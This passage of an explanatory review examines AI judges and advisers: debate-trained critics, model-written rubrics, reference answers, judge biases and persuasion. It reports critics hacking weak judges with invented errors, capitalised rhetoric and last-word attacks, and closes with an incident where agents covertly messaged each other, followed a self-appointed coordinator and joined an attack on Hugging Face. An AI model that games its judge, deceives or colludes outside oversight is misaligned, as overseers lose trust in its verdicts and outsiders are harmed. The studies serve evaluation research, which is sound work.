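Kenton and colleagues also instructed the models writing solutions to give wrong answers. One early solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, presumably because right answers won more votes, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level.

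Critics told to mislead the weakened judge did not improve in the same way. They kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing them, although the author's accuracy still rose about as much as usual. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a fairly mild test. Habits from earlier training may be harder to remove. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that a critic they had first trained to defer on one topic unlearned this only slowly, and more slowly with weaker judges.

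### Limiting the critic's words

Kenton and colleagues got their main result only after limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary experiments without this limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long answers by writing longer and longer critiques. It soon won on almost every problem, and the author's accuracy collapsed.

They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits worked, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

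The limits also restrict honest critics. A critic can report in 50 words that a program fails on a particular input, but it may need far more to explain why a long proof depends on an unjustified assumption. Kenton and colleagues worry that the limits could prevent the critic from making some substantive objections and so cause the judge to miss subtle flaws. Even with the limits, critics still used empty rhetoric, writing in capitals and insisting that the judge must reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

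The critic had an advantage because it saw the solution before responding, while the author had to write one that would survive any objection. Kenton and colleagues partly accept this imbalance. They compare the ideal critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", who argues one side regardless of the facts. They accept that the critic may lie if this helps produce an accurate author, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the author's first response.

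### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both author and critic on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The author became accurate even though the critic was clearly hacking the judge. The author's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than when it was rewarded for correct answers.

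Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, the critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the author could no longer reply. The same happened to a stronger judge, but more slowly. Wells and colleagues blame the debate's rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and always gave it the last word.

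An author can still improve under such a judge. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but later passes only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 42%. But right solutions still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. The author stops learning only when the critic wins so consistently that right and wrong solutions get the same reward. This may be why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues left their critic unrestricted.

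Kenton and colleagues point out that they used harder problems and more capable models than Wells and colleagues did, and that they updated all of the model's parameters. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (word fragments). A capable author also leaves the critic few real errors to find, which could make the critic more likely to raise empty objections.

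The results agree more than these differences suggest. Wells and colleagues let their critics write several hundred words per turn, and Kenton and colleagues also saw critics hack the judge when the critics had no tight word limit. Neither team has shown how much of the difference comes from the limit and how much from the models or problems. Wells and colleagues also report only one training run per setting, and say they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

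### Does the critic need training at all?

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by selecting from many attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored each solution paired with each of its critiques. Favouring the solutions that score best simulates training the author, and favouring the critiques that lower the score most simulates training the critic.

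On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding unselected critiques prevented the drop. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on programming problems, formal proofs or grid puzzles.

Gould and colleagues leave open the possibility that training a critic helps. They may have selected too weakly, the problems may have become too easy once a critic was present, and random variation could have hidden a small benefit. To save money, they turned off the models' reasoning, so critics sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. Because they selected separately for each problem, they couldn't observe a critic learning a trick that works on all of them.

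In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, a frozen critic was no better than no critic. This may be because an author has time during a long training run to learn what a fixed critic misses, but has no chance to learn this when solutions are only selected from 50 existing ones.

Selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, where the strongest critiques contained a specific counterexample. But one critique that Gould and colleagues present as successful contains an error. The problem is to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two tips, starting at the centre, the program's formula gives 6. After a weak critique that also gives 6, the judge puts the chance that the program is right at 59%. After a stronger critique that gives 4, the judge's estimate falls to zero. The correct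 answer is 5, so the judge is right to reject the program, but the critique's counterexample is wrong.

The correct number is 5. The first move reaches one tip, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other tip then takes three more moves on average. The program is wrong, so the stronger critique led the judge to the right verdict, but its calculation was wrong too. It had been selected because it convinced the judge, not because its arithmetic was correct.

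### An adviser's record before and after training

Early in training, the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. A judge would therefore have been wrong to trust an objection because the critic had those instructions.

The critic in the earlier example objected to 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones. Suppose training raises those rates to 98% and 90%. If 30% of solutions are wrong, an objection now raises the chance of an error only to 32%, compared with 77% before training. A judge that relied on the critic's record from before training would therefore trust its objections far too much, even though the critic now objects to more of the wrong solutions.

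A critic trained to win arguments may still be able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well. But when a solution is correct, training to win arguments gives the critic little reward for saying so. A good record from before this training therefore doesn't show that the critic's advice is still reliable afterwards. A developer who wants to use it as an adviser has to measure its error rates again, both after this training and after any further training.

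## Criteria and reference answers written by other models

A judge can test a critic's claims against the work, even when the critic has learned to win arguments. A criterion such as "the program should be short" isn't a claim about the work, so the judge has to compare it with the wishes of its principal, the person or organisation it is judging for.

But judges are usually told to obey the criteria they are given. The judging prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tells the judge to follow the rubric strictly and not to consider its own opinions or outside knowledge. This may make verdicts more uniform, but it stops the judge from using the knowledge it would need to notice a bad criterion. A mistaken criterion also does more damage than a mistaken critique, because it affects every verdict that uses it instead of just one.

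### How models write criteria

Developers let models write criteria mainly because experts are expensive. For the medical benchmark HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues.

The simplest way to generate criteria is to give a model only the task. In the version that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the model identifies the type of task, outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues also describe methods in which a model compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, studies past failures, or extracts criteria from documents such as academic surveys and court judgments.

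A model that writes criteria from the task alone has to guess what the user left unsaid. If it writes them by comparing two answers, it may base a criterion on an irrelevant difference, such as length.

In training, the judge's verdicts on the criteria become a reward, often through the weighted formula given earlier. The criteria can also change during training. DR Tulu, one system in the survey, adds criteria that penalise tricks the model has recently learned. In other systems, a single model writes both the criteria and the answers, and improves at both together. Chen and colleagues present this as a way to rely less on outside supervision, but it also removes an independent check on whether the criteria still match what people wanted.

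### When model-written criteria help

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written criteria with human ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair, and a judge that guessed would agree with them half the time. Annotators wrote the human criteria for each task from its instructions, without seeing the answers. Seven models then judged the pairs without criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the human criteria. The table shows how often they agreed with people's choices.

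| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from writing its own criteria, and the other judges gained less than seven. Human criteria added another 22 to 28 points, so these models were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. Generating more criteria didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated rubrics instead of four, its agreement fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria chosen at random.

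The absolute figures understate how well judges do on ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. In many pairs, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, which explains how some judges did worse than guessing. The gap between human and model-written criteria is more informative. It may be somewhat inflated, because the human criteria and the preferences both came from people, who probably share some ideas about quality, and because reviewers tested some of the human criteria on sample answers.

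The models' criteria left out much of what people considered essential. Five methods of generating criteria recovered only 26% to 54% of the human ones, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may have been reasonable additions.

Missing criteria could reverse a verdict. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written criteria required an answer to admit this. The model's criteria required particular software libraries and design patterns, and the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years, but gave no interest rate. With the model's criteria, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted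 one that assumed 3%.

Unnecessary criteria can be just as harmful. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges with a hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, while judges with a model-generated one passed at most 4.2%. Judges using the generated checklist rejected every flawed report, but only because they rejected almost all reports. Nearly all the generated checks that correct reports failed concerned something outside the brief, such as whether the report recommended disabling anonymous access.

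When a report must pass every check, each unnecessary check gives a correct report another chance to fail. A correct report with an 80% chance of passing each of twelve such checks has only a 7% chance of passing them all. Shortening the generated checklist to four checks raised the share of correct reports that passed, but only to 20.8%.

Judges also made errors when they had no criteria. When asked for a free-form verdict, they passed every correct report, but they also passed 75% to 100% of reports that had missed a finding, because no one had told them to check for completeness.

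Chen and colleagues cite a case where naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 55.6% to 42.9%. Together, these results suggest that model-written criteria help when they remind a judge of something the task requires, and do harm when they add requirements that nobody set or distract from the ones that matter.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that a model recovered more of the experts' criteria when it repeatedly divided broad criteria into narrower ones than when it wrote a flat list, even after allowing for the extra attempts. But a list of criteria may not capture some kinds of quality at all. In one set of legal tasks that Chen and colleagues cite, scores based on criteria had a correlation of 0.150 with the quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons between pairs.

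### Does the verdict depend on the work?

A judge with good criteria still has to apply them to the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge does so by training classifiers to predict its verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the conversation or the answer. Most of the criteria came from HealthBench, and the judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The classifiers did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8 out of 1.

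Bagaria and colleagues argue that it shouldn't be possible to predict a judge's verdict from the criterion alone. But some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 90% of answers are polite and 20% name the right dose of a medicine. Someone who always predicts that answers will meet the first criterion and fail the second will be right 85% of the time, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

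Bagaria and colleagues' other experiments are more informative. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. When they kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

Flaws in the test may explain some of these failures. An answer that mentions no dose satisfies neither "names the right dose" nor "names a wrong dose", so reversing the criterion shouldn't always reverse the verdict. The model that wrote the altered texts was also small and may have made mistakes. Still, the judge's insensitivity to changes in the answer is too large to dismiss easily. A stronger judge might do much better.

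Stronger judges can make a different mistake by treating a requirement as optional. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the human-written criteria required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge recognised that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

Finer grades also make criteria harder to apply. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two possible grades to 57% with five. Guessing is less likely to succeed with five grades, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

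### The same rule, alone and in a list

Judges can also interpret a rule differently when it appears beside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each judge considered every rule in a separate request, then all 57 in a single request.

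In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57. In another example from Liao and colleagues, an AI told someone who was "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. gpt-oss-120B judged that this might encourage illegal behaviour when it was given only the relevant rule, but with the full list it judged that the AI was encouraging safe behaviour.

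Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant difference between the two settings, and judges were almost always more lenient when given the full list. Many of the largest differences involved style, such as being warm or concise. But all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a rule against an AI pursuing objectives it had not been given.

Liao and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules, counting one broken rule as a violation of the set. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules and 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

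Part of that increase may come from how they combined the verdicts. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time when it sees a single rule. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% over two separate requests, but 44% over 57. The comparisons of individual rules don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the list itself makes judges more lenient.

They don't show which verdict is right. A judge that sees only "be creative" may criticise a plain factual answer that the other rules would justify. The drunk-driving verdict is harder to defend, because neither person should have been driving.

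The judges' overall verdicts nearly always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, so they were combining their findings correctly but interpreting individual rules more leniently. This may be why requiring a verdict on every rule wasn't a reliable fix, since it reduced the inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two.

Training Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdicts agree with its separate ones reduced its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exemptions also helped. Two revised versions made the judge consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations where it hadn't been, and inconsistent on 4.0% where it had been. Both methods were designed to increase agreement, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. A developer could reasonably use separate requests for the few rules that an AI must never break,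 and a single request for matters of style.

### Reference answers

*No Free Labels* (2025) used human verdicts on 1,200 model answers to test how much reference answers help judges. The questions included 160 new ones on business and finance. Judges agreed with people less often on questions the judges couldn't answer themselves. As in *Do Before You Judge*, a reference written by the judge helped only if the judge could already answer the question. Human-written references improved agreement with people overall.

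Model-written references can also be wrong. According to the paper, many of those in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were incorrect, and the researchers had to correct them before running their tests.

In one case, the researchers gave GPT-4o a false reference that mixed up annuities with individual retirement accounts, a type of American savings account. They told it in the prompt that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o listed the reference's mistakes and marked the accurate answer as correct anyway. The researchers saw this behavior several times, but only with GPT-4o.

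The judges that Lee and colleagues tested also overrode some references. But when a swapped reference matched the answer a judge would have given without it, the judge followed that reference almost as accurately as an original one.

Overriding a reference is risky when the judge may be the one that is wrong, but always following references turns every error in them into an error in the verdicts. The human annotators for *No Free Labels* handled this better by grading as if the reference were correct and recording any errors they found in the notes. A judge could likewise return its verdict with a separate warning about the reference, which would let a developer correct the reference once instead of relying on each judge to notice the problem.

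Even an accurate reference can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers that judges had marked by comparing them with references. The judges wrongly accepted five answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out other correct answers. On 26 correct answers that didn't match the references, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with a reference was therefore strong evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was often a reason to look for more evidence.

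### Checking a rubric before relying on it

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that small edits to a rubric can shift a judge's verdicts even when the judge still passes its benchmark checks. Developers should therefore test a rubric on the kind of work it will be used to judge, and retest it after every edit.

The most direct way to test a rubric is to apply it to work whose quality is already known. A few examples can reveal a very bad rubric. If judges using a checklist pass only 4.2% of correct reports, a single correct report has about a 96% chance of exposing the problem. Smaller faults need more examples, since a rubric that wrongly rejects 15% of good work still has a 4% chance of passing 20 good examples in a row.

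The examples should include bad work too, or the most lenient rubric will look best. *From Structure to Validity* uses answers written to violate particular criteria, and counts a judge as correct only if it identifies all the violated criteria and no others. This test can also reveal a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

People should label these examples before they see the AI's verdicts. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Labels produced that way would make the rubric look better than it is.

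Some developers use known preferences to filter criteria automatically. *OpenRubrics* (2025) keeps a generated rubric only if it leads to the same choices as those recorded in the preference data. *Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026) describes a filter that splits broad criteria, removes those that overlap or conflict, and flags any that seem to reward worse answers. A person should still look at the flagged criteria, because some may be sound. In the savings example, a weaker model might have been more willing to admit that it needed the interest rate.

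A developer can also compare individual verdicts with and without the rubric, since the total score doesn't show how many changed. Gemini 3 Flash's own criteria raised its agreement with people by 1.6 points, which could mean that they corrected 2% of its verdicts and made almost none wrong, or that they corrected 20% and made 18% wrong. Reading the cases where the verdict changed would show which happened and which criteria were responsible. If an expert can write criteria for a small sample, the developer can also check whether the expert's rubric and the model's rank the same answers similarly, as *Rubricon* (2026) does.

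Rewording the rubric is useful when nobody knows the right verdicts. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate how risky a panel's verdict is from whether it changes when they alter the rubric or the order of the answers, how uncertain the judges are, and how well each judge's confidence fits the rest of the panel. On one benchmark, the panel was wrong 34% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time on the half of the verdicts with the lowest estimated risk. However, a stable verdict can still be wrong. The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested often kept its verdict even after they reversed the criterion.

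None of these comparisons directly shows whether a criterion belongs in the rubric. Someone has to check that by tracing the criterion to the principal's stated aim. The check about anonymous access would fail this test because it had nothing to do with the brief. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers tested the human criteria this way, though the study doesn't measure how much that contributed.

Tracing has to allow for requirements that the principal implied. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them. Tracing also has to go both ways, from each criterion to the request to find unnecessary criteria, and from each part of the request to the rubric to find missing ones. In the database example, only the second direction would have revealed that the rubric had no criterion for whether the task was possible.

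A judge could do this tracing itself if its developer gave it the principal's original request and allowed it to object. It would probably miss some of the same things as the model that wrote the rubric, especially if they were the same model. It shouldn't silently drop a criterion it disagrees with, because the developer would no longer know what standard had produced the verdict. It would be better to instruct the judge to apply every criterion and separately list any it can't trace to the request.

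## Studies of how judges are swayed, and cases outside the laboratory

A judge with sound criteria can still respond to the wrong features of an answer, such as its length or layout. To test for this, researchers change how an answer looks or sounds without changing its substance, and count how often the judge reverses its verdict. They don't need to know which answer is right, because a cosmetic change shouldn't affect the verdict. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, identified 12 potential biases and built a system that automatically edits answers to test for each one.

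### What a reversed verdict means

Some verdicts would change on a second run even if nobody edited the answers. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, a researcher rewrites the losing answer in each pair as a list, and 15 of the rewritten answers now win. The judge may prefer lists, or its verdicts may just vary from run to run. Every rewritten answer lost the first time, so any changed verdict counts as a win for a list. To measure the effect of the lists, the researcher has to know how many verdicts would have changed without them.

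*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives an idea of how large that number can be. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had to find the step at which a task went wrong. When the researchers paraphrased a short passage without changing its meaning, up to 46 of 285 verdicts (16%) changed. About as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed. Those judges had many steps to choose from, which leaves more room for change than a choice between two answers. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when only the order of two answers was switched.

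A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a judge is good either, since a judge that ignored the answers entirely would never reverse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore also tests edits that a good judge should react to, unlike changes of layout, which it should ignore. In these edits, a model rewrites scientific sentences to claim more than their evidence supports, while keeping the tone the same and the length nearly the same. Comparing the reversal rates for the two kinds of edit measures the judge's sensitivity, much as comparing how often a judge yields to right and wrong advice does.

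### Length, lists and citations

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases in cases where AI judges and people disagreed. To measure how strong each bias is, the researchers took cases where the two had agreed, edited the text, and counted how often the judge's decision changed.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when answers were rewritten as lists, and 36.6% in a separate test that changed their length.

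The smaller figures could be mostly ordinary variation, since paraphrasing alone can change that many verdicts. Such variation is less likely to explain the effect of lists. But some of these edits may change an answer's substance as well as its style. An answer that focuses on implementation may be more useful to someone who has to implement it, and a comprehensive list may include points that the original left out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its figures are a poor guide to current judges.

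Researchers have found similar effects for claimed authority and confident wording. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length, authority and assertiveness, and found that even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

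If researchers know which answer is correct, they can count a judge's mistakes instead of just its changes of verdict. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test that adds invented citations to wrong answers but not to right ones. A judge that then switches to the wrong answer has made an error. However, the procedure also degrades the correct answers, so the judge may be reacting partly to that.

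A real citation to a source that supports the claim is evidence, and so is the confidence of a speaker who is usually right when confident. But Basta and colleagues' tests suggest that a judge without access to the source often can't tell a real citation from an invented one.

Nearly all of these experiments change the answer being judged, not the advice the judge receives about it. A critique can also be long, confident and full of citations, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the judge favoured long ones. But a judge that resists a misleading answer may still accept a misleading argument from an adviser.

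*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a judge which resists a bias by itself may not correct it in another model's reasoning. In its experiments, which covered nine models and four biases, one model read another's reasoning before giving the final verdict. If an irrelevant feature had swayed the first model, its reasoning was in effect bad advice. Kimi-K2.5 was the best at resisting several of the biases by itself, but it was poor at correcting biased reasoning from Qwen2.5-72B. The model that corrected such reasoning best also varied with the bias. GPT-4o did best when the cause was authority, majority opinion or distracting material, and GLM-5 did best when it was a tendency to agree with the user. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge which ignores fake citations in an answer will also ignore them when an adviser builds an argument on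 them.

### When persuasion is legitimate

A developer who wants a judge to learn from advice needs one that arguments can persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines persuadability in law, where a court has to be open to both parties' arguments but shouldn't decide for whichever party has the better lawyer.

Suttle and Lillis, of Maynooth University and University College Dublin, chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The appeal judges had disagreed in every case, so competent lawyers could defend either side. Four advocate models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, each written by a different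 advocate, and decided who should win.

Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so each would win about half the time if the choice of advocate made no difference. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the judge. When the difference between advocates was greatest, the more successful one won between 63% and just over 90%.

The averages slightly exaggerate the effect, because the measure counts any departure from 50% as persuasion, whichever advocate benefits. With only about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the advocates would still score about 54% by chance. Even so, the results were statistically significant for every judge.

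A judge that is hard to persuade may have a firm view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the choice of advocate, but it evidently had no firm view. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, its decision changed in 58% of trials, more often than the 50% expected from coin tosses. In another test, judges decided a case without arguments and then saw an argument only for the other side. GPT-5-nano changed its decision 82% of the time.

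Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed their decisions in only 7% to 19% of the same one-sided trials. When larger models resist weaker advocates, they are therefore more likely to be following their own view of the case.

Reversing the order changed 11% to 18% of the decisions of the large Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Suttle and Lillis treat nearly all of the order effects as larger than ordinary variation between runs, but their figures don't clearly support this for Gemini. With the larger reasoning budget and no arguments to read, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would then disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the unusual answers were spread across the appeals. Reversing the order changed 11% of Gemini's decisions, which is within that range. The order probably did matter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time.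 Two runs should therefore disagree in at most 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions.

Claude also responded strongly to seeing its own earlier decision. With the larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the opposite view in 11% of cases when it saw only the new argument, and in 55% when the conversation also included its original decision and the argument came as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Kumaran and colleagues had found the reverse with Gemma, which was less likely to change an answer it could see. Showing a judge its own verdict beside a critique may therefore make it either more or less likely to change that verdict.

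### Better arguments or better rhetoric?

The stronger advocates may have won because they made better legal points or because they wrote more persuasively. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these explanations by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real parties had made. If weak advocates mainly lacked good points, the summary should help them catch up. The differences between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

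In a more direct test, the same advocate argued both sides but had the summary on only one. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. If the eight results were independent, chance would produce this outcome less than 1% of the time, but they are not independent because they share advocates and cases. Legal content probably persuades these judges, though most of the effects were small.

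Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and said which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. This suggests that the AI judges respond to something the graduates didn't value, but the evidence is weak because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

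The effect of offering more arguments varied between judges. All four Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

Suttle and Lillis can't say how much of the persuasion was legitimate, because their cases have no agreed answers. Liu and colleagues, who studied human judges, avoided this problem by using detective stories with a known culprit. A similar test for AI judges would use arguments that make the same points with different rhetoric. Any difference in the verdicts beyond normal variation would be a response to style.

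### Judges reading their own answers

When a model chooses its own answer over another model's, it may be biased, or its answer may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers counted two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale.

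Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. It saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers counted a preference only if it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline from pairs written by other models, in which they designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times:

$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{chooses its own answer}) - P(\text{chooses the target answer})$$

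LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, for a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency, choosing its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference.

The baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does. They define it so that each answer in a pair serves as the target in turn, which means a judge that always chose the longer answer would choose the target exactly half the time. If that judge also wrote longer answers than other models, it would nearly always choose its own and appear strongly biased towards itself. The baseline does correct for judges whose verdicts depend on the order of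 the answers.

A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, rather than because it recognises its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of similar ability for comparison. On mathematics problems, this removed about 99% of the measured self-preference on average, although Qwen2.5-72B's fell only from 54% to 20%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still significantly preferred their own answers.

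In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher out of eight than the other judges did. Telling judges which model had written an answer didn't explain the bias. This is consistent with judges favouring their own style or sharing the assumptions behind their own answers, in which case removing the model's name would not be enough to make them fair.

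These studies all found that some models favour their own answers, but their results differ on how many do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred other models' answers in one study, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, preferred its own in another. The models, questions and methods all differed, so developers have to measure their own judge's bias on their own task.

### Judges and advisers from one family

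A judge that favors its own style may also favor that of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) looked for this in judges that evaluate text about images. Among models based on Qwen, nine of 12 pairings favored the related model. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favor the related model about 7% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive. It fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges score similar models higher even after accounting for accuracy.

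If the same preference extends to critiques, a judge would accept more objections from a related adviser, whether right or wrong. Related models also share errors, so the judge would most trust the advisers whose mistakes it is least likely to notice.

The self-preference studies don't establish that familiar-sounding critiques sway judges, because their judges compared answers, not critiques. The critique experiments can't settle the question either, because the judge and the critic came from the same model family in all five of Elasky and colleagues' main pairings. Their judges may have followed the critic because its objections were sound, or partly because the critiques sounded familiar. Having an unrelated model reword the same critiques would help distinguish these explanations.

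### Agents that took assignments from another agent

Experiments measure how easily models are swayed under conditions that researchers choose. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which nobody had set up as a test, models followed messages from a source with no authority over them.

OpenAI ran separate agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software service. Many later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some recipients divided the work and passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received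 assignments that originated with the coordinator.

The agents' principal was OpenAI, which had not appointed a coordinator. The coordinator had chosen its own name, and the other agents knew it only through its messages. The agents also developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage their joint work. These words resemble instructions from someone in charge, but the agents sending them had no more authority than the recipients.

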